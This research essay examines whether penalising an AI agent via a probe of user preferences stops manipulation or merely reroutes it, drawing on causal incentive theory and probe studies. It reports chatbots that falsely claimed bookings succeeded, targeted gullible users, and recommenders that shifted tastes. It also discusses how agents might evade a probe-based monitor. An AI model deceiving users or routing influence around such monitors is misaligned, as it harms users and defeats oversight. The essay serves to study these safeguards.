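# Training against a probe of user preferences, and whether manipulation moves elsewhere

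## How a trained agent can profit from changing what its user wants

Many AI systems learn by trial and error to earn a high score, which often depends on how people respond, such as whether a reader clicks or a chatbot user presses the thumbs-up button. Such a system can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. One proposed safeguard is to find where the system's internal computations represent the user's preferences, then train the system not to change what is represented there. It is an open question whether this would stop the manipulation or only move it somewhere the designers are not looking. No published experiment appears to have run the whole procedure on user preferences, so most of the evidence comes from theory and related experiments.

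### Rewards, policies and models of the user

In a news app, the program that picks articles for readers is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions. Its *reward* is the number that training pushes it to increase, in this example one point per click. Its *policy* is the rule it learns in training for choosing actions, such as showing a fourth football story after three clicks on football stories. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of training methods that adjust a policy, over many rounds, towards whatever brought more reward.

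The agent in such an app observes what users do and has to guess why. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. They differ in a *preference variable*, which is a quantity, in the world or in a model of the world, that stands for what the user wants. The agent never observes this variable directly, but it can earn more clicks by inferring it, so training favours agents that do.

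A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents its surroundings, including the user, and predicts what will happen. In a neural network it is often implicit, spread through the *activations*, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites two cases where researchers found something like a world model. Agents that had learned to play capture-the-flag had activation patterns that tracked the status of the flag. Language models trained only on transcripts of a board game came to represent the state of the board.

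A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that estimates a chosen quantity from activations. In the capture-the-flag case, a probe could use the agent's activations at a given moment to estimate the probability that the other team holds the flag. In the news app, it might return 0.8 for a reader's interest in politics. One of several known limits of probes is that an accurate estimate does not guarantee that the agent uses the quantity to choose its actions.

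### Two ways to earn a click

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a simple version of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. The designers wanted better predictions, but they didn't specify how the recommender should improve its accuracy.

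A recommender can profit from changing its users' tastes when some tastes produce more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that more content is available for some tastes, and that strong tastes can bring more engagement than lukewarm ones. In their simulation, users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a good guess about what they want succeeds more reliably. One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the current step only, and another learned, by reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the long run. The second earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and drove users far from their starting tastes into one narrow region of tastes.

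The researchers then scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had held at the start. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99. The long-run recommender, which had been the more successful of the two, scored −0.08, so its users were getting almost nothing they had originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which influencing users is rewarded, and they say that not every real setting will be like it. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that an ordinary training method can teach a recommender to act on it, but not how common the incentive is.

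This sort of influence lowers a system's reward at first and raises it later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which a system can show conspiracy content to Bob, a user who initially dislikes it. The system loses 100 points the first time it does so, but the exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure earns 100. The system breaks even after the second exposure and comes out ahead after the third, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him.

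Making the agent short-sighted is an obvious but fragile remedy. Krueger and colleagues simulated recommenders that learned only from immediate results, then added an outer loop of training that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. User interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, although the measure of performance stayed the same. The incentive to change users' interests already existed, and the outer loop exposed the learners to it.

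### Side effects and means

Every recommender changes its readers somewhat, even when that change isn't the reason for the recommendation. A field experiment on the social platform X shows how hard it is to tell whether it is the reason. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following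 the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

So a real feed can change people's opinions. But the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm favoured those posts *because* changed opinions would bring more engagement later. The shift may be a by-product of promoting whatever people click on today.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the distinction precise with the idea of an instrumental control incentive, or *control incentive* for short. An agent has a control incentive over a variable when an optimal agent gains reward by influencing that variable. The agent's choice must affect the variable, and the variable must affect the reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks meets both conditions, since posts shape opinions and opinions shape later clicks. If opinions had no effect on reward, any change in them would be a side effect, and the recommender would have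 no control incentive over them, however large the change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call preferences *delicate state*, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. They propose removing the agent's incentive to control this state by training it on an objective that counts only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the state. The agent can still change preferences as a side effect. In their simulation, users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even a recommender that picked at random caused some drift.

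A change in a user's preferences is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. People change their minds because of good arguments and new evidence, and a system rewarded for preventing this would also be dangerous.

### Tastes, beliefs and weaknesses

An agent can also profit from a person without changing what the person wants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. When its booking tool failed, one chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The user still wanted the same ticket after the lie, but now believed it was booked.

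In another of their settings, users arrived with a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them approved of a chatbot that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to recognise those users, whose descriptions marked them as gullible or over-dependent, and to encourage them while giving sensible advice to everyone else. It earned reward by exploiting a desire these users already had, so a measure of how far it had shifted their preferences might well have stayed near zero. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, by contrast, is a change of preference in the ordinary sense.

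Real cases will mix these. In their analysis of Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues group preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", because each affects how a person judges what the system does. The 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues also raises the concern that an AI system may not separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, or may divide them differently from the way people do. This matters for probes because a designer who looks for a preference variable is assuming that the agent has one.

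### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. Manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. "Deliberately" is hard to apply to an AI system because researchers have no agreed test for its intent. A control incentive can partly substitute for intent, so manipulation here means influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason and that serves the agent as a means to reward.

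Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Many accounts treat it as hidden influence, and Carroll and colleagues think in their survey that some covertness is probably required. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it is a standard form of manipulation that can work on someone who fully understands what is happening. Researchers and lawmakers also differ on the role of harm. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails. Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Their definition would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, although the program would be useless without that influence.

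Under this definition, a user whose preference changes because of a good argument has not been manipulated, while the false booking can succeed as manipulation even though the user's preferences stay the same. Counting manipulative tactics is also no substitute for measuring their effects. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

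Theory also doesn't settle which changes to permit. Carroll and colleagues imagine another Alice, who asks an assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up eating badly but truly content, which would have horrified her earlier self. They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and found that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

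### Protecting the preference variable

A safeguard that leaves the agent nothing to gain from changing its user's preferences is attractive because the designer doesn't have to say which preferences are good or list every trick the agent might use to change them.

An early version keeps the protected variable outside the agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks the user actually makes. Changing the user then brings no extra reward, because the model that sets the reward stays the same. The model must predict what the original user would click, without absorbing the effects of earlier posts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that if the model is built from past user data, a recommender that optimises against it can still, on one plausible reading, count as influencing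 people in a goal-directed way.

Another version penalises the agent for changing what the user wants. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, this penalty reduced a long-run recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised its score, judged by users' original tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. The improvement depended on an estimate of preferences that the researchers computed separately from the recommender.

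The proposal at issue here takes its estimate from inside the agent. Designers record the agent's activations while it deals with users whose preferences they know, and fit a probe that recovers those preferences. During further training they apply the probe to the agent's own predictions and subtract a *probe penalty* from the reward. In a simple form, the agent trains on

*R* − λ |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

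where *R* is the ordinary reward, *p*₁ is the probe's reading of the preference the agent predicts after its action, *p*₀ is a baseline reading, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If *p*₀ is the preference before the action, the penalty discourages good arguments along with bad ones. A designer could instead set it to the preference the user would have developed anyway, if someone can estimate that. The alternative to a penalty is to cut the connection: compute the reward as though the preference had stayed at its baseline, so that moving it brings no gain.

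### Where the influence could go

Suppose the designers of the news app do all this for a reader's taste for partisan politics, and the penalty falls almost to zero. The app may really have stopped changing its readers' tastes, and may now get fewer clicks because it serves the tastes they already have.

But the same low penalty could appear while readers keep becoming more partisan. Training may have changed how the network represents their tastes without changing the agent's behaviour, so that the probe's output stays steady but no longer tracks those tastes.

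The probe may also be accurate, and readers' tastes stable, while the app influences readers in another way. It might make them falsely believe they are missing urgent news, or learn which of them cannot stop scrolling late at night. Here, as with the altered representation, influence has shifted from a path the probe reads to one it does not, which is called *rerouting*. The penalty does not distinguish any of these outcomes, so telling them apart requires separate measurements of what readers now want, what they believe, and how the app got them to click.

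Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) anticipated part of the difficulty in their causal analysis, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They warn that an agent's lack of incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. If angry readers click as predictably as partisan ones, and the same posts make readers both angry and partisan, an agent with no incentive to make readers partisan may still have an incentive to show them those posts.

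## Removing the incentive by cutting the causal path through preferences

If an agent manipulates its user because changing the user's preferences earns it reward, one remedy is to design the training so that changing them earns no reward. The most developed theory of how to do this comes from causal modelling and involves no probes or neural networks. It assumes the designer already knows which variable to protect, so it describes something close to a best case for training against a probe, in which the probe is sure to work.

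### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem in which each node is a variable and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. One node is the agent's decision, one or more are its reward, and the rest describe its surroundings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposed using these diagrams to work out, from the arrows alone, which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe or control.

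A diagram of the news app has an arrow from the choice of posts to the reader's opinions, and another from her opinions to her clicks. A third goes directly from the choice of posts to her clicks, since she will click on an interesting post whether or not it changes her opinions. The diagram also has a node for the opinions she held before the app showed her anything. The app would get more clicks if it could change those too, but no arrow leads to them from its choice of posts.

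In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path following the arrows from the decision to the reward passes through that variable. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not. An older test checked only whether the agent would benefit from setting the variable. Carey and colleagues pointed out that, under that test, a chess program had an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring one about.

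Formally, let *U* be the agent's total reward, *X* the variable in question and *d* some alternative decision. *U*(*X*_d) is the reward the agent would get if it made its optimal decision but *X* took the value it would have had under *d*. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* makes the expected value of *U*(*X*_d) differ from that of *U*. In the news app example, the reader would see the optimal posts but hold the opinions she would have had after an evening of gardening articles. If this changes her expected clicks, the app has a control incentive on her opinions.

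If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values in the model. A path makes an incentive possible, but the diagram does not show whether one exists in the actual case or how strong it is. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds that nobody has yet established how often the incentive exists when the diagram allows it.

### Delicate state and stability

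Farquhar and colleagues describe delicate state as *subtle*, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence easily harms it. A state can be subtle because nobody can rank its possible values, as with political opinions, or because it would be wrong to build such a ranking into a machine. It can also be subtle because people could agree on a ranking but don't trust the designers to write it down correctly, or because the law forbids the reward, as with rewarding an agent for deliberately moving a market price.

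Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They guess that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to many influences at once, but they say that stability is hard to prove and always a matter of degree. If the shift in opinions in the field experiment on X was a side effect, political opinions are less stable than they guessed.

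### The path-specific objective

To train an agent on a path-specific objective, the designer first chooses a default action, *ā*. For the news app, this might be the posts a simple, trusted recommender would have shown. The designer then estimates how the reader's preferences, *Z*, would develop after the default action. Finally, the designer scores each possible action *a* by calculating its consequences as usual, but using the preferences estimated for the default action wherever the calculation needs *Z*.

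In symbols, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

*U*(*a*, π, *Z*(*a*))

where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards and *Z*(*a*) is how preferences develop if it takes action *a*. The path-specific agent maximises the expected value of

*U*(*a*, π, *Z*(*ā*))

The preferences in this second expression are the same for every action the agent considers, so the agent can't raise its score by changing them. In the diagram, the designer has deleted every path from the action to *Z*. The direct path from posts to clicks remains, so the agent still learns to recommend posts people like.

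A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a forum post criticising this approach, gives a simple example. An app lines up five posts, each reached by a link from the one before, and the reader leaves at the first link she doesn't click. She has a 50% chance of clicking each cat link. Her chance of clicking the first panda link is only 40%, but reading one panda post makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every panda link after it. Five cat posts average about 0.97 clicks and five panda posts average 2, so an ordinary agent shows her pandas. If the agent's calculation instead holds her taste for pandas at its starting level, she has a 40% chance of clicking each panda link. Five panda posts then average about 0.66 clicks, so the agent shows her cats.

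Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the preferences that go into the formula:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how preferences would develop if some hypothetical policy were choosing the posts. They consider this the most principled option, but it needs a simulator good enough to run the alternative history.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule about how preferences tend to develop, for example that people grow slightly fonder of their favourite topic over time.
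- A *fixed state* keeps preferences as they are now, which is reasonable if they would have changed little. The proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences is of this type.

The baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive comes back. If the baseline uses the preferences that the agent's own action would produce, training with it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

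It also helps if the baseline does not depend on what the agent is currently disposed to do. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) presents an early version of the idea, which Taylor credits to Chris Olah, and shows what can go wrong. An AI is supposed to ignore its own effect on whether someone presses its shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, it scores a point for each paperclip it makes, and if someone does, it scores most by having shut down at once. If the AI is disposed to make ten paperclips, someone will press the button, and it would then score more by shutting down. If it is disposed to shut down, nobody will press the button, and it would then score more by making paperclips. Neither action is best by the baseline it produces, and the only consistent solution is for the AI to choose at random between the two.

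### Ice cream and drifting tastes

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective on a toy problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route, and the agent can knock the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
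| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person ends up in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects 10. If barging counts as a harm worth −11, its score is −1. The path-specific agent judges every plan as though the person stayed on the path, so it values the short way at 0, even after barging. It therefore takes the long way and earns 1, and its score is still 1 when harm is counted because it has harmed nobody. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have worked equally well here, but they designed the method for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

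They then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the harm counted. So the agent ignores its own power to change the delicate state but still takes advantage of whatever state it finds. In a recommender this is often desirable, since people whose tastes have changed for other reasons will want different articles. But it also means the objective does not stop an agent from exploiting a weakness a user already has, as the chatbot in the study by Williams and colleagues did.

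The second test used the recommender simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a sample of users, a small neural network picks an article for each one, and the network gets a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often. The outer loop copies the best recommenders every ten steps.

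Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific calculation to the scores that the outer loop uses to compare recommenders. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

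The drift slowed but did not stop, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, even if a recommender picks it at random. Their preferences also drift faster when they see the same topic more often, as happens when a recommender predicts their tastes well. Krueger and colleagues had tried moving each recommender to a new group of users at every step. In this simulation, their method reduced drift at first but increased it in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

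These users are designed to be unstable, and real people may be less so. Still, the result complicates any test of a safeguard, because users' preferences could change even if a designer removed the incentive completely. The change alone would not show whether the agent was manipulating them.

### Preferences the user never had

The path-specific calculation depends on what the reader would do if the app showed her one thing but her preferences developed as if it had shown her another, and nobody can observe that.

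Experiments can supply the answer when the effect is only one step away, but generally not over more steps. Suppose that tonight's posts affect whether the reader opens the app tomorrow. Opening it leads to more clicks, which the objective should count, and to further changes in her preferences, which the objective should ignore. To score a post that would bring her back, the designer has to assume that she opens the app tomorrow when counting her clicks, but that she does not open it when working out her preferences. An experimenter can randomise the posts she sees, but cannot make her both open the app and not open it.

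This problem disappears in a simulator, because the designer sets the rules and can run the same reader twice with the same random draws. For real data, Carey points to assumptions proposed by Carroll and colleagues, under which a designer can infer hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences. Carey and colleagues had earlier suggested training the prediction model on users who have each seen only one post. The commenter with the panda example objected that this leaves much less useful data and may produce a much worse recommender. An inaccurate estimate does not restore the incentive as long as it stays independent of the agent's action, but the agent may then serve preferences that the real user does not have.

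Armstrong and Gorman found a more serious problem, in which the agent keeps manipulating people after the designer has removed its incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide the weapon made the difference and buy it. To prevent this, the designer has the algorithm predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

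Suppose the opponent can carry either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more and is no better. The player learns from either one that swords are useful. The safeguard works here. With the ranking held fixed, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

The safeguard can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate maces and also begins to learn how to fight with one. These two changes always occur together, so the algorithm has no data on players who have learned about maces but still rank the two weapons equally, and those are the players whose purchases it now has to predict. The data fit two explanations equally well. If the algorithm has learned that the ranking drives purchases, the safeguard works. If it has learned that the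 knowledge drives them, holding the ranking fixed changes nothing, and the algorithm keeps choosing opponents with maces. More data would help only up to a point, because the rare players who show one change without the other may not be typical. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and whose behaviour then determines how the algorithm treats everyone.

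One of the researchers behind the control incentive agreed that a variable isn't safe just because the agent has no incentive to influence it. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish it from influence as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than that, because the agent can learn to behave *as if* it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Another commenter suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed too, but noted that each extra variable held fixed makes the algorithm worse at selling anything. With enough variables fixed, it would do little better than picking opponents at random.

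If a real user reads about politics every night for a month, her opinions, knowledge, mood and habits will probably all change together. A model trained on her clicks will then have difficulty identifying which of these made her click.

Carey raises a different problem, using an example from Paul Christiano. A designer can remove a control incentive from the diagram without changing the physical system. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the long-run value of each action and then pick the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram represents the whole system as an agent seeking reward, the agent has a control incentive on the future state of the world. If it represents only the last step as the agent, whose goal is to pick the highest estimate, the agent's effect on the future state counts as a side effect. Any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the system's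 objective in either case.

### Teaching, persuading and deceiving

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used path-specific objectives to prevent one agent from deceiving another. They define deception roughly as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops this notion of intention, in which an agent intends the outcomes that give it its reason for choosing a policy. Carey shows that the path test also applies to intention. If no path to reward passes through a user's opinions, an optimal agent cannot intend to change them in this sense.

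In one of their two games, a signaller is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. Always defending earns it 2.9 on average, because the opponent takes it for strong even when it is weak, while retreating when weak earns 2.8. An ordinary agent learned to bluff by always defending. With the path from the signal to the opponent's choice removed, the agent learned to be honest and earned slightly less.

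In the other game, the signaller knows a number and the other player has to bet on it. The signaller's reward depends only on that bet. A correct bet usually earns it the most, but occasionally a particular wrong one would earn it more. The path-specific agent learned nothing, since influencing the other player was its only source of reward. The method removes helpful influence, such as teaching and honest persuasion, along with harmful influence. A different method, which checked each new policy for deception before adopting it, learned the best honest strategy in both games. But it had to test every possible situation and needed a safe policy to start from, which is feasible in a toy game but much harder with people.

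### Cutting a path or penalising a reading

A cut removes the path from preferences to reward, while a probe penalty leaves that path in place and adds another, from the action through the preference to the penalty. As Carey observes, penalising an agent's impact on a variable therefore gives the agent a control incentive on that variable, because the agent gains by keeping it close to the baseline.

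If a friend gets a user interested in jazz, a path-specific recommender will start to suggest jazz, but a recommender penalised for any departure from her original tastes has an incentive to steer her back to them. Carey thinks cutting the path suits a designer who worries that the recommender itself will manipulate users, while the penalty suits one who wants it to protect users from other people, for instance by suppressing content meant to make them more extreme.

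An agent may also accept a penalty if it gains more reward than it loses. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 10, moving the reading by 0.2 subtracts 2 points, and the agent will do it to gain three extra clicks worth one point each. Under a path-specific objective, those extra clicks don't count, however many there are.

The penalty is easier to apply in one respect, because it can compare the spread of preferences in a population under two policies. An experimenter can estimate this by giving different feeds to different groups, without needing to know what any one person would have wanted if they had seen a different feed.

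When the penalty uses a probe, the reward depends on the probe's reading of the user's preference rather than on the preference itself. The model therefore has an incentive to control the reading, and it could still manipulate the user in ways the probe doesn't detect.

A designer could also try to use a probe to cut the causal path. The designer would use it to find where the agent's world model represents the reader's preferences, then overwrite that part with its baseline value whenever the model predicts the reader's clicks. The agent would then get no reward for keeping the probe's reading steady, but the designer would still have to find all of the preferences that matter.

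### The part of a preference that nobody located

Suppose the designer of the news app finds only part of what needs protecting. Let *Z*₁ be the located part, such as the reader's support for one political party, and *Z*₂ the missed part, such as her hostility to the other party. Posts affect both, and both affect her clicks, so the diagram has one path from the action to reward through *Z*₁ and another through *Z*₂.

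The designer applies the path-specific objective to *Z*₁, and the agent now maximises the expected value of

*U*(*a*, π, *Z*₁(*ā*), *Z*₂(*a*))

Her support for her own party no longer depends on the action, but her hostility to the other party still does. The guarantee covers only the preferences the designer located. The path through *Z*₂ is intact, so by the same theorem the diagram still allows a control incentive on *Z*₂.

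The app still may not make her more hostile, since hostile readers may click no more than anyone else, or the app may have no posts that would make her so. But the method was attractive because it let the designer rule out manipulation without knowing such things, and that is no longer possible for *Z*₂. Whether the cut also leads the agent to push harder on *Z*₂ depends on how the two combine to produce clicks.

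Armstrong and Gorman's mace example suggests that even the protection of *Z*₁ may be weak. If the reader's support and hostility rise together in the data, a model of her clicks may attribute the whole effect to hostility. Holding her support fixed then doesn't change the predicted clicks, so the agent keeps showing her the posts that raise both.

Farquhar and colleagues consider a related case in which the agent cannot observe part of the delicate state. Their proof still works, but only if the cut also blocks the paths through the unobserved part. The agent can then no longer compute the objective, although a designer who knows the unobserved part can. This does not help if nobody has thought of that part, or if a probe has missed it because the network represents it somewhere else. Farquhar and colleagues also list deciding what the variables are, and observing psychological states such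 as beliefs, among the main obstacles to using the method in practice.

Designers may also deliberately choose not to treat something as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues consider deciding what counts as delicate an ethical choice. Their simulation did not protect loyalty, but a designer worried about compulsive use might want to protect it too.

Another approach cuts paths to later rewards whatever they pass through, so it does not require locating preferences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent never receives reward for what happens later, so by the same path test it has no control incentive over later states or rewards. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing tonight from a change in taste that increases rewards next week, even if nobody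 had identified that taste.

An AI trained on approval would still have an incentive to influence the approver, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The researchers say their method cannot prevent sycophancy, telling people what they already believe, because a single flattering answer can get immediate approval. If the approval comes from the user, such as through a thumbs-up button, a chatbot can still gain from manipulating the user within a single reply.

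## What a probe finds when it locates a preference variable

The causal methods start from a diagram that already has a node for the user's preferences. A neural network has no such labels, so a designer who wants to protect a preference inside one has to find it among thousands of activations. Researchers can now learn a good deal about a user from these activations, but most of their probes detect demographics or the model's guesses about the user, and very few detect what the user wants.

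### Building a probe

To detect a taste for partisan politics, the news app's designer needs reading histories from people who have also answered a survey about their politics. The designer records the network's activations on each history at one *layer* (a stage of the network's computation), fits a formula that predicts the survey answers from these activations, and tests it on readers whose histories weren't used to fit it.

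The simplest formula is a *linear probe*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so *p* can serve as the probability that the reader likes partisan politics. For a taste measured on a scale, the designer leaves σ out.

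The probe's weights *w* define a direction in activation space. The probe's reading rises when the activation *h* moves along *w* and does not change when *h* moves at right angles to it. A penalty on the reading therefore does not penalize anything the network encodes at right angles to *w*.

A chatbot computes activations for every word of a conversation, and evidence about the user may appear at any point. Some probes average the activations over all the words. Others are attention-based and learn how much weight to give each word. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used attention-based probes to detect false claims and checked that the probes were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases with a reading of 0.8 should be positive. Calibration matters for a probe penalty because the size of the reading sets the size of the penalty.

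Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, gave an early demonstration on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot now several generations old. They could not find real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write thousands in which the user had an assigned age, gender, education or social class. To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word. The probes' accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that they were not just detecting the words of the conversation.

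### From demographics to wants

Later studies used newer models and subtler cues about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied them to conversations that only hinted at these traits. When a user mentioned a job, the probe's gender reading in the three larger models correlated with women's share of that job in the United States at between 0.79 and 0.87.

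A model can also be wrong about its user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a probe's readings with the model's *revealed belief*, meaning what the model's later answers take for granted. For example, a model that recommends a dress for a friend's wedding reveals a belief that the user is a woman. The probe was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On real conversations, it agreed with the model's revealed belief about gender more often than with the user's actual gender.

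In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what a model assumes its user is looking for, which is closer to a preference. They had language models score prompts on nine dimensions, including how much the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information. They then trained linear probes to predict those scores from the activations of two Llama models.

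The closest case to the news app is a study of the platform X. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, had no access to X's recommender, so they reconstructed the 256 numbers it uses to represent each user. They used published descriptions of the system, data on who follows whom, and 2.5 million recommendations of accounts to follow. One direction in the reconstructed space ordered users from left to right politically. The political labels also came from who follows whom, which may have somewhat raised the correlation between the labels and users' positions along that direction.

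*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used a probe to predict which of two replies a person preferred. A looped transformer passes its input through the same layers several times.

The table reports some results as AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study | What the probe reads | Result |
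|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Demographics | 94–98% correct |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, chatbots | Demographics | AUC 0.92–0.99 or higher |
| Choi and colleagues | Model's belief about gender | 73% match with revealed belief, 61% with actual gender |
| Cheng and colleagues | Model's belief about what the user seeks | AUC 0.81–0.85 for the larger model |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, X | Political leaning | Correlation 0.887 |
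| *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* | Preference between two replies | About 61% correct |

These studies used different models and measures, so the scores in the table aren't directly comparable. Still, the near-perfect scores all come from predicting demographics in artificial conversations, and the one probe that predicted people's own choices did only modestly better than chance.

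Some of the high scores also come from easy tests. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a model's beliefs about 13 attributes of its user, including political orientation, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. They trained one set of probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On similar prompts, those probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. On natural conversations, they scored only about 0.4, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. A designer who trains a probe on role-played users could therefore penalise a variable that hardly matters with real users.

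### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

If a probe reads a variable that the network does not use, penalising the reading does nothing about the agent's behaviour. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction, leave the conversation as it is, and see whether the output changes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

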